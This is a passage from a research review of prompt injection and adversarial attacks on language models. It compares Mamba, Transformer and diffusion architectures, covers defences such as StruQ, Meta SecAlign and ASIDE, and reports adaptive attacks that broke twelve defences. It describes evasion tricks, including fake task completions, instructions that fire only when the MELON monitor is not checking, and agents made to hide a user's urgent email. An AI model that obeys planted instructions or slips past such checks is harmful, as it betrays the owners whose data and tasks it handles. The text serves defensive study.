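Here $h_t$ is the hidden state after token *t*, $x_t$ is the vector for that token and $y_t$ is the output. $A_t$ determines how much of the old state is kept, and $B_t$ determines how much the new token adds. Both depend on the new token. The model can therefore be trained to keep important information and drop the rest, but whoever supplies the tokens also gets some control over what it drops.

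Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose that each of *L* consecutive tokens shrinks the old state to at most a fraction *ρ* (rho) of its size. What remains of the old state is then at most

$$\rho^L\, \lVert h_t \rVert$$

With *ρ* = 0.5, no more than 1.6% of the earlier state remains after six tokens. If the last token also adds a large contribution, the state depends almost entirely on the attacker's tokens. The team searched for six-token sequences with this effect. After the best one, the state in Mamba's first layer was almost the same whether or not an informative text had come before it. In a Transformer, extra tokens can draw attention away from earlier ones, but the earlier tokens' vectors remain.

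To test whether this affects answers, the team wrote true-or-false questions about the abstracts of 120 research papers. Each prompt contained the relevant abstract, then a short phrase from the attacker, six irrelevant abstracts and finally the questions. The team scored the answers so that 0 meant no better than guessing and 1 meant perfect.

The comparison between Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, a Transformer of the same size, is about as close to like-for-like as anyone has come with language models. Both were trained on the same collection of text, and neither had received instruction tuning. Seven phrases in ordinary language reduced Mamba's score by 62% on average, from 0.242 to about 0.09, while Pythia's average score rose slightly.

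The 62% drop in Mamba's score, from 0.242 to 0.09, corresponds to a smaller drop in accuracy, from about 62% to about 55%, when guessing would give 50%. The effect appears to be real, since five of the seven phrases caused a statistically significant drop. But Pythia had answered only about 52% of the questions correctly before the attack, so its accuracy had little room to fall before reaching chance.

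Le Mercier and colleagues therefore added SmolLM3-3B, a Transformer that answered every question correctly without an attack and almost every one with it. Pythia's low score was thus not the only reason a Transformer could seem unaffected. However, SmolLM3-3B, unlike Mamba, had been instruction-tuned. Jamba-1.7-Mini, a much larger instruction-tuned hybrid, also withstood the seven phrases, although seven-eighths of its layers are Mamba layers. Its attention layers may have recovered the lost information, or its size and training may have protected the model. An instruction-tuned Mamba model of comparable size would help settle the matter, but the team knows of none that is openly available. They base their claim about the architecture on the mechanism instead.

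Most of the drop in Mamba's accuracy came from the form of the phrase rather than an instruction to forget. In a larger set of phrases, one that imitated the end of a completed task and called the earlier text safe to keep lowered the share of correct answers by 5.4 percentage points. A matching phrase with an instruction to delete the text lowered it by 7.5. Mamba-2, a later version, was less affected by the original seven phrases, but a search aimed at that model found others that reduced its score to zero.

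This is good evidence that architecture can create a weakness, but the weakness is in the Transformer's rival. It also differs from prompt injection, because the attacker makes the model lose information rather than giving it a new task.

### Attacks on attention and on tokens

The Transformer has weak points of its own. Mahmood and colleagues designed an attack that uses a vision Transformer's attention weights to find the parts of a picture where changes matter most. It combines this with information from a convolutional network to defeat a defence that uses both kinds of model. The attacker must know both models in detail. The defence worked well against the attacks the team tried without that knowledge.

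Attacking tokenisation requires less knowledge. A missing or swapped letter can make the software split a word into unfamiliar tokens, though a person would hardly notice it. Vitorino and colleagues found that typing errors changed the labels of 50% to 90% of the film reviews they tested. Their program altered fewer than two words per review on average, but it needed 339 to 381 queries to find an effective error. A provider could notice this by watching for long series of nearly identical queries. A spam filter that counts whole words can also miss a misspelt one, so the basic trick doesn't depend on the Transformer.

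Vocabularies also contain special tokens, such as end-of-text markers. Le Mercier and colleagues used a program to search for damaging sequences, and it found one containing such a token. This sequence reduced the performance of Mamba, Jamba and Pythia to chance level, though Pythia had not been far above chance before. The instruction-tuned Transformers they tested withstood it. Because the sequence affected models with and without attention, the team does not count it as evidence of a weakness specific to Mamba.

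### Prompt injection outside the pure Transformer

Le Mercier and colleagues also tested prompt injection directly, comparing Jamba with two Transformers from Meta's Llama family on three tasks, including spam detection. In the simplest version, the attacker added an instruction to the input. In other versions, the attacker put a lead-in before the instruction, such as text that made the original task look finished. The scores measure the attack's success, so lower is safer.

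| Model | Instruction alone | With a fake completion | With several lead-ins combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini, mostly Mamba | 0.490 | 0.713 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Transformer | 0.403 | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Transformer | 0.272 | 0.398 | 0.165 |

Jamba, which is not a pure Transformer, was the most vulnerable of the three models to planted instructions, so prompt injection does not require a pure Transformer. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the Transformer is necessary, but an eighth of Jamba's layers still use attention. An instruction-tuned model with no attention would be a better subject.

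The team also argues that the lead-ins help against Jamba because they overwrite its hidden state. The table supports this less well. A fake completion multiplied the attack's score by about 1.46 for both Jamba and the larger Llama model, which has no such hidden state. The combined attack did worse against that Llama model because one of its lead-ins, which told the model to ignore earlier instructions, seems to have backfired. The three models also differ in size, training data and developer, any of which could affect how readily they follow an attacker's instruction.

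Diffusion language models provide another comparison. They start with blanks or random tokens and fill in or revise many positions at once, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token after another. Many still use Transformer layers. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) explains that DiffusionGemma, for instance, builds on Google's Gemma. Comparing these models with ordinary ones therefore shows the effect of changing the order of writing but not of removing attention.

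The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that jailbreaks developed for ordinary language models transfer poorly to diffusion models, but that attacks designed for the way diffusion models fill in blanks have high success rates. Vision Transformers similarly resisted many attacks made for convolutional networks, but not those made specifically for Vision Transformers. A new design can therefore protect a system until attackers study it.

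These attacks were jailbreaks, and they show little about how a diffusion model would treat an instruction hidden in an email. *Only What You've Signed up For* describes the use of diffusion models in agents with tools as "comparatively underexplored", so it is too early to say whether diffusion models resist prompt injection better.

Among the four layers, the evidence points mainly to training and the interface. BERT has attention but was not trained to follow instructions, and planted text can only change the label it outputs. Jamba has mostly Mamba layers but was trained to follow instructions, and it carries out planted ones. The interface matters because it determines whether the instruction and the untrusted text arrive together and what the model can return. None of these experiments varied the model's connections to other systems.

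The results for Mamba and for transferred attacks show that the architecture still affects which attacks work. But nobody designed BERT, Mamba or Jamba to keep instructions separate from data, so their results don't show whether an architecture built for that purpose would resist attacks better.

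## Can a model keep instructions and data apart?

Everyone who builds on language models will have to plan for prompt injection permanently unless developers can build a model that uses untrusted text without following instructions in it. Researchers have measured how well ordinary models keep instructions and data apart, and some have built models that are meant to do it better.

The difficulty is visible in the attention sum. When a model is about to write its next token, attention at position *i* adds up value vectors from all the positions so far. Some of those positions, *T*, hold trusted text from the developer or the owner, and the others, *U*, hold untrusted text, such as a stranger's email. The sum splits into two parts:

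$$z_i = \sum_{j \in T} a_{ij}\, v_j \;+\; \sum_{j \in U} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, base an impossibility argument on this split. The model adds the two parts into one vector, which contains no record of how much came from each. If three positions have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and only the last belongs to the stranger's email, then 9% of the weight falls on untrusted text. Training can make that share tiny but not zero, because the exponentials in the attention formula are always positive.

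A mail agent that gave an email zero attention weight could not summarise it. The agent has to use the email's content without following any instructions in it, and the attention formula has no term for that distinction.

The vectors that enter the first layer don't distinguish instructions from data either. An ordinary model has one embedding per token, so "send" has the same embedding in the owner's request and in the stranger's email. Pant and colleagues compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on the tokeniser. The model also encodes each token's position, but position doesn't show who wrote the token. An attacker can also imitate marker tokens, unless the software removes them from his text.

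A model can still infer the source from context, much as a reader can usually tell a quoted letter from the text around it.

### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model does this. They treat a model as a function *g* of two inputs, an instruction *s* and some data *d*. They then add a short, unrelated request *x*, called a probe, to one input or the other and compare the answers:

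$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(g(s,\; x + d),\; g(s + x,\; d)\big)\Big]$$

*D* is any measure of how much two distributions of answers differ, and 𝔼 means an average over many tasks. If a model joined its two inputs into one text, that text would be the same in both cases and the score would be zero. A model that treated data purely as data would carry out the probe only when it was in the instruction, and would score high.

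Nobody can compute *D* over all possible answers, so the team used a shortcut. Each probe has a one-word answer that is unlikely to turn up otherwise. For example, the instruction asks for the sentiment of a paragraph about a disappointing product, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The separation score is then

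$$\widehat{\text{sep}} = \frac{\text{probes answered in the instruction but not in the data}}{\text{probes answered in the instruction}}$$

The team also reports utility, the share of all probes that the model answers when they are in the instruction, as it should. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes there, and answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its utility is 80%, and its separation is 25%, because it left 20 of the 80 unanswered when they were in the data.

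The test contains 9,160 items. In 2024, Zverev and colleagues ran it on nine models, putting the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Separation ranged from 13.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Google's small Gemma-2B. Newer and larger models often did worse than their predecessors. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, compared with 56.6% for GPT-3.5, and Llama 3 scored lower than Llama 2. The team suspects that weaker models have trouble doing two tasks at once and so leave the probe unanswered. Gemma-2B fits this explanation, since it answered only 36.7% of the probes even when they were instructions.

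The scores are low partly because developers train models to do what users ask, and this test put the data where a user's request normally goes. The probes were harmless questions. Some came with phrases that stressed their urgency, but the team did not adapt the probes to each model's weaknesses. The score therefore describes typical behaviour and is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve.

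The team then tried three remedies. They looked for the best wording to tell the model which part was data, had a program search for up to 20 extra tokens that improved separation, and fine-tuned the models to prefer answers that ignored the probe. These are the averages for the seven models with openly available parameters:

| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
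| Better wording | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Extra tokens found by a program | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning nearly solved the problem as measured, but the models became less likely to follow instructions. The share of probes in its instructions that Llama 2 answered fell from 83.3% to 16.5% after fine-tuning.

GPT-4 was an exception, as better wording raised its separation to 95.3% and its utility to 96.6%. The team warns that the test may have favoured GPT-4, which had generated much of it. GPT-4 also still answered hundreds of probes it had been explicitly told to ignore. The team suspects that a real solution will need something new, perhaps in the architecture.

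### Markers, rankings and special training

The easiest remedies to apply change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to show the model which part of the prompt is data. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the owner's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which agents encounter planted instructions. Against AgentDojo's standard attack, which uses the same wording every time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the planted instruction in 30% of cases without a defence, 28% with Spotlighting and 21% with Prompt Sandwiching. The paper also mentions rates as low as 1% for these defences, but that figure comes from combining Spotlighting with a model already trained to resist injection, whose rate was only 5% without Spotlighting.

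Another approach is to train the model to rank its sources. Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed such an instruction hierarchy in 2024. They fine-tuned models to give some kinds of prompt priority over others, with plain data at the bottom. If the owner asks for a summary and an email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, the model is trained to follow the owner's request.

A ranking settles conflicts between orders, but an attacker can write an order that doesn't appear to conflict with the owner's. He can present it as a formality that the agent must complete before it can do what the owner asked. An agent that puts the owner first may then comply to get the owner's task done. Nasr and colleagues found that such text worked against Prompt Sandwiching, which also relies on emphasising the owner's request.

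StruQ, short for "structured queries", imitates the defence that ended most SQL injection. The software uses reserved markers to put instructions and data in separate blocks, and developers fine-tune the model to follow only instructions in the instruction block. The training examples include planted instructions that the model should ignore. Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, uses similar training on a larger scale. It reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 35% to 5%.

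StruQ resembles a parameterised query in that the software sends instructions and data separately. But a database engine can't run a parameter as a command, while the model has only learned from examples not to follow instructions in the data.

### Rotating the embeddings of data

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed the vectors themselves. The software that assembles a prompt can usually distinguish the owner's text from text that came from an email or a web page, so it can give the model a label for every token, separately from the text. An attacker can't forge the label because he controls only the text.

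Before the first layer, ASIDE rotates the embedding of every token labelled as data by 90 degrees and leaves the other embeddings alone. It takes the numbers in each vector in pairs, swaps them and changes one sign:

$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \dots) \;\mapsto\; (-x_2, x_1, -x_4, x_3, \dots)$$

For example, (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2). Their dot product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, so they are at right angles, and the same holds for every embedding and its rotated version. "Send" in an email now starts as a different vector from "send" in the owner's request. Rotation preserves the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, so words within the data keep the relations to one another that the model learned in pretraining. The team tried other angles on one model, and 90 degrees gave the best separation.

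They fine-tuned six models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on about 52,000 ordinary tasks that included no attacks. For comparison, they trained a standard version of each model, with markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. They also trained a version with ISE, an earlier design that adds a learned vector to each token's embedding, depending on the token's source.

ASIDE raised separation by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with the standard versions. The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded. In one, the attacker planted instructions in emails, web pages and other documents. In the other, the attacker added an order to print a particular word.

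| Model | Planted in documents, standard | Planted in documents, ASIDE | Print a word, standard | Print a word, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0% | 4.8% | 44.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8% | 3.0% | 45.3% | 31.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% | 4.1% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 14.5% | 60.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.2% | 2.8% | 47.0% | 8.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1% | 0.5% | 33.4% | 9.6% |

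The average rate for instructions planted in documents fell from 14.7% to 4.9% across the six models. ISE only reduced it to about 12%, so the way a design represents a token's source matters.

The gains are uneven. Two of the Llama models followed the order to print a word almost as often as before. The standard Qwen3 model's rate on that test had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points over three runs, so it is unclear how much of its improvement is real. Mistral's utility on the separation test fell from 45.0% to 25.3%, although a broader test of answer quality showed no decline. ASIDE helped less against users who attacked the model directly. It improved results by about nine points on two tests and by little or nothing on two others.

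To test whether the rotation itself was responsible, the team took a finished ASIDE model and gave the tokens of the planted instruction unrotated embeddings, leaving everything else the same. The model then followed the instruction nearly twice as often.

In another experiment, they trained a simple classifier to tell instruction tokens from data tokens by looking at the vectors inside Llama 3.1. With ASIDE, the classifier succeeded every time from the start. In the standard version, it became reliable only after several layers. So the standard model had fairly good information about which text was data, but it still followed some of the planted instructions. Evidently, training also has to make a model use this information.

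These results come from fixed attacks on small models that answered a single request. Zverev and colleagues left longer exchanges, where it is harder to decide how to label text, for later work. When an agent summarises a hostile email and then works from its own summary, it isn't obvious whether the software should label the summary as data.

### What adaptive attacks did to the defences

Attackers who know about a defence can adapt to it. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences against attacks that adapt in this way. For most of these defences, the inventors had reported near-zero success rates for the attacks they tried.

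Ten of the twelve defences address prompt injection. Four of these are Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, StruQ and Meta SecAlign. Another four (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) are filters that scan text for attacks. The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks instead. The team did not test ASIDE.

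In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes a text, sends it to the defended system, scores the result and uses the best attempts to write new ones. For AgentDojo, one language model wrote the new attempts and another rated them from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries to the system for each case. For some other defences, the program also retrained the attacking model during the attack. The team also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

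The next table shows results for two of the four models in the automated AgentDojo tests. "Fixed" refers to the standard attack, and "adaptive" means at least one of up to 800 tailored attempts worked.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
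| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The defences based on training did no better. Meta SecAlign, which had reduced the fixed attack's success rate to 5%, followed the planted instruction in 96% of cases. The attack succeeded every time against StruQ, mostly by imitating text from the developer. The two jailbreak defences failed in 98% and 100% of cases.

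Attacks on tests that use a secret word show why it is hard to separate instructions from data by their effects. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and flags the text as containing an instruction if the model fails to repeat the word. The team got past this test with text that redefined the terms of the task, so that a model told to judge the sentiment of a message classified it as spam or legitimate mail instead. The model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

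MELON runs the agent twice, once with the owner's request and once with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call can't have come from the owner's request, so MELON blocks it. The program evaded this check by writing instructions that applied only when the agent was not summarising. With Llama 3.3, it succeeded in 76% of cases without a description of how MELON works and in 95% with one.

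Some of these attackers had more information than a stranger sending an email would have. The attack on StruQ used the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal, and the attacks on the filters used the filters' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues defend these conditions by comparing them to those in ordinary security research, where a defence has to withstand an attacker who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. Another limitation is that the AgentDojo results come from only 80 cases.

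The table also suggests that Spotlighting helped GPT-5 Mini, where adaptive attacks succeeded 47% of the time with it and 75% without it. Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defences add no robustness, which is true of the other three models they tested. The difference for GPT-5 Mini may be partly chance, since they report that separate runs of the search vary a great deal. Training also had some effect, as the median successful attack on Meta SecAlign took 37 attempts, compared with 14 for the Llama model it came from. Whether that increase protects a system depends on how expensive each attempt is for the attacker.

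PIGuard withstood the most attacks of any defence tested with Gemini, but it also reduced the share of AgentDojo's normal tasks that Gemini completed, from 74% without a defence to 39%.

People were better than programs at breaking defences, the reverse of what researchers had found with image classifiers. The contestants and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The contestants together broke all 29, and the search broke 69%.

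Nasr and colleagues call prompt injection and jailbreaks instances of the same problems that adversarial machine learning has studied for a decade, which favours the view that these are known threats. The way the defences failed also supports this view, because researchers had tested them on fixed or weak attacks, as earlier researchers had done with adversarial images. But the team also concludes that testing these defences now resembles computer security more than work on images, because human experts write the best attacks by hand for each target. Two of the team, Carlini and Tramèr, also co-wrote the position paper in which Rando and colleagues argue that these problems have become harder to solve and evaluate, so the two papers are not independent assessments.

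All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and their rates may not hold for the models of 2026. Rates can vary widely even between models of the same year, as they did between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. A published injection rate means little unless the developer also states how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could learn from them. GPT-5 Mini's rate, for example, was 0% against one fixed attack and 75% when the attacker could adapt and had up to 800 attempts.

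### A proof of impossibility

Another defence might still work even though twelve have been broken. In June 2026, Pant and colleagues, three independent researchers, tried to prove that perfect prevention is impossible for models that process trusted and untrusted text in the same way.

Their proof concerns a property they call Semantic-Faithful Control. Let *C*(*s*, *u*) stand for a model's control decisions when it receives trusted text *s* and untrusted text *u*. These include whether to refuse, which tool to call and what to write to memory. The property requires that

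$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; C(s, u) = C(s, u')$$

where *u* ≡ *u'* means that the two texts have the same meaning. An email and a translation of it, for instance, should lead to the same decisions.

The argument begins with the problem of recognising where text came from. Imagine having to guess from one vector inside the model whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

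$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of vectors from the two sources, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the distributions never overlap, TV is 1 and the error is zero. If they are identical, TV is 0 and guessing is no better than tossing a coin. With a TV of 0.9, the error is ½ × 0.1, so even the best method guesses wrong 5% of the time.

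Next, the split attention sum shows that untrusted text contributes to the vectors from which the model computes its decisions. Finally, people can write the same request in endless ways and training covers only finitely many, so correct behaviour on the training examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the shared process can guarantee the property, and therefore that nothing there can prevent every prompt injection.

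The formula for the error is standard, but it gives an error above zero only if the two distributions overlap. They clearly overlap for single embeddings, since the word "the" has the same embedding wherever it appears. Deeper in the model, each vector combines information from its context, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there without proving it.

They support this assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared 300 system prompts with 300 user messages using maximum mean discrepancy, which is larger when two sets of vectors differ more. The discrepancy was 0.61 at the embeddings, rose to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at layer 31, near the output. They interpret this as a partial separation that the model fails to maintain.

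But this is not total variation distance, and its values can't go into the formula. Two sets of vectors that never overlap can score well below the maximum, so a value of 0.76 does not establish that these sets overlap. System prompts also differ from users' messages in topic and style, and the measurement can't distinguish that from a difference in how the model treats the two sources. Putting the same texts in both the system prompt and the user's message would have been more informative.

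The proof has a larger gap at the end. Finite training can't certify the property, and Pant and colleagues infer from this that the property fails for some pair of texts. That doesn't follow, because a model may behave correctly on texts that nobody has checked. Testing examples also isn't the only way to certify a model. Certified defences for image classifiers, for example, rest on proofs that cover far more pictures than anyone could train on. Nobody has such a proof for the meaning of a text, partly because nobody can state precisely when two texts mean the same thing, but that is a different obstacle from the one in the theorem.

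Every classifier that learns from examples has the same limitation of finite training. A spam filter is trained on a limited number of emails, and its owner can't be sure that it will classify every rewording of them the same way. Keeping trusted and untrusted text in separate networks wouldn't remove that uncertainty. Finite training therefore can't explain what is special about Transformers or prompted models.

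The biggest problem is the choice of property, because Semantic-Faithful Control allows a model's decisions to depend on what untrusted text means. A mail agent might forward the whole mailbox whenever an email asks it to, in any language, wording or code. It would fully satisfy the property, because emails with the same meaning always get the same result, but any stranger could use it to steal its owner's mail. An agent that lacks the property can be safer, for example because it can't read an encoded order that it would have followed in plain English. The theorem does not cover plainly worded injections, which anyone can write.

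The experiment accompanying the proof doesn't show a failure either. Pant and colleagues tried five known attack techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused the harmful request every time. The models' answers changed in length and tone, which Pant and colleagues take as evidence that untrusted text reaches the relevant parts of the model, though they acknowledge that this doesn't violate their property. The refusals are also weak evidence that the models can keep instructions and data apart, because the requests were harmful in themselves, unlike a request to forward an email.

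Pant and colleagues say that ASIDE escapes their theorem because attackers can't forge its labels, but this seems too generous. ASIDE marks data with a rotation, but the model still adds trusted and untrusted vectors together in the attention sum, and it has to learn what the rotation means from a finite number of examples. If finite training rules out a guarantee for ordinary models, it also rules one out for ASIDE. In practice, the ASIDE version of Llama 2 7B printed the attacker's word in 43.7% of cases.

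The proof supports only the narrower claim that training on examples does not by itself provide a guarantee. The NCSC's David C had reached a similar position without a theorem when he wrote that prompt injection may never go away.

### What would settle the question

A better proof of impossibility would have to cover plainly worded injections and show that any model able to do useful work with strangers' text will sometimes carry out an order that its owner did not authorise. This requires a definition of an unauthorised order, which is hard to write because an owner may tell his agent to do whatever a colleague's email asks. The colleague's instructions are then data that the agent should act on. Zverev's separation score avoids such cases by using probes unrelated to the task.

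An experiment could also do much to answer this question. A developer could train two versions of a large model, identical except that one receives an unforgeable label for every untrusted token. Attackers would get full details of both versions, thousands of attempts and the help of human experts, and the developer would check that both versions still did their ordinary work. If the success rate of attacks on the labelled version stayed near zero as attempts increased, while attacks on the other kept succeeding, prompt injection would look like a fixable flaw in how current models represent text. If attacks succeeded against both, the missing label would not be the main cause, and the general ability to follow instructions would become a more likely one.

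A good result for the labelled version would still be provisional. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence in a test never proves that it is robust.

The split attention sum already allows one kind of guarantee in principle. A designer could set the attention weights on untrusted positions to exactly zero in every layer and at every position that feeds into the model's choice of tool. The second part of the sum would then vanish, and no wording in the untrusted text could affect the choice. Pant and colleagues exclude such designs from their theorem for this reason. However, the agent could not choose an action because of something it had read in that text, so it could not decide to update the calendar after reading in an email that a meeting had moved.

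## Who can attack, and at what cost

The people who took over the Remoteli.io bot in 2022 needed only a Twitter account and a sentence. Researchers who fool image classifiers usually need a program to calculate changes to the image, and either a copy of the model or a great many queries to it. This contrast is weak evidence that prompted models brought in many new attackers, because it compares amateurs attacking a language model with specialists attacking a classifier, and amateurs attacked classifiers too.

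### Why programs search pictures well and text badly

The strongest attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel. If *L* is the error on picture *x* and *δ* is a small change, then

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L$$

Suppose a picture has two pixels with gradients of 0.5 and −2, and the attacker may change each by 0.1. Raising the first and lowering the second increases the error by about 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.25. A real picture has many thousands of pixels, so tiny changes can together cause a wrong label.

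Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters. An attacker who lacks them can estimate the gradient from many queries, or attack a substitute model and hope the altered picture also fools the original.

For text, the corresponding estimate for replacing token *a* with token *b* is

$$L(e_b) \approx L(e_a) + (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_e L$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is always a jump, because most points between two embeddings don't correspond to any token.

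Programs can still use the gradient as a hint. The well-known Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attack uses it to shortlist replacement tokens, tries many of them and keeps the best. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of only 20 tokens. Rando and colleagues say that such programs typically produce gibberish, which is easier to notice than an ordinary sentence.

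Other attack programs work without the target model's gradient. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one that adds random tokens to a planted instruction and keeps those that make the attacker's desired response more probable, which requires access to the model's probabilities. Another uses a language model to write attempts in ordinary language and requires only the target's answers.

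People attacking by hand can use approaches that are hard to express as a score for a program to maximise, such as inventing a persona or building up to a request over a long conversation. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. These totals cover the whole contest, so they don't show what one person could do in an afternoon.

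### Pictures and sound

When a model also accepts images, the attack program again has an input it can change slightly. The software turns pieces of the image into vectors, which the model processes together with the text's vectors, so an attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate a gradient for every pixel.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that the automated attacks of the time did not reliably make text-only models break their rules, but that small changes to a picture could make models that accepted pictures do so. Developers of commercial models usually keep the parameters secret, so an outsider has to prepare the picture on another model, which makes the attack harder.

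Sound is also a series of numbers that a program can adjust. But *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study which found that none of the existing gradient methods worked directly on real speech recognisers. Another team attacked such a system without querying it, by making educated guesses based on knowledge of audio. Hiding commands to the voice assistants of the 2010s took similar expertise, although plainly spoken commands also worked.

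An attacker can also put ordinary words in a picture. Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots, so they read whatever text appears on the screen. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which participants planted text in places such as adverts and sidebars. Attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time against screenshot-driven agents and 4.8% of the time against agents that received text from tools. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, attacks succeeded more often through screenshots (16.2%) than through tools (8.9%). The competition tested text that an ordinary person could write on a page, so its results don't show how much an expert could gain by adjusting pixels.

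### What attackers did to classifiers

Few people could have attacked classifiers if attacks had required gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence that anyone outside research used gradients in attacks. In August 2022, they searched the more than 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

They then examined phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A commercial detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022 and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The team checked about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, changed the style of a company's name, or left the name out. These tricks are decades old and require no knowledge of machine learning.

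The team admits that they can't prove how any particular page was made. They also examined only pages the detector was unsure about, so they would have missed any page it confidently misclassified. The evidence shows that simple tricks were common and sometimes worked, but it can't rule out rarer, more sophisticated attacks.

Later work on other detectors is consistent with this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers software for detecting network intruders, repeats the observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It cites Apruzzese for this rather than reporting a new search. It adds that such systems don't let outsiders send test queries, and that blind changes are the most practical attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who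 tries random changes and keeps the best. The gradient mainly saves the attacker work by identifying where a change matters most.

The number of queries can also be a poor measure of how much time and work an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two experts, used only 320 queries but finished on the 42nd and last day. The third team was one person, who used 608 queries and finished on the 12th day. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, apparently with a program that needed little attention. The winners had waited to see how others did, so their 42 days overstate the work involved, but an attacker with a deadline might still prefer the third or fourth team's method.

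Large websites also make repeated queries harder by layering their checks. Facebook checks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for suspicious activity, and only then for forbidden content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check he failed, so he learns little from the attempt. An operator can use the same layers of checks to protect a prompted model.

People without special training could therefore attack classifiers all along. Being able to attack in ordinary language has changed what they can accomplish more than who can try. A phisher can get a page past a detector by blurring a logo, but can't make the detector forward someone's email that way.

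### Two competitions against agents

Public competitions give the best measure of how well people can attack models with words. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of one that the security company Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Participants tried to get agents with simulated tools to break their instructions, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They could address the agent directly or plant text in material that it read.

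Dziemian and colleagues describe a successor competition limited to indirect injection. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide the attack. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email and must make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 report |
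|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
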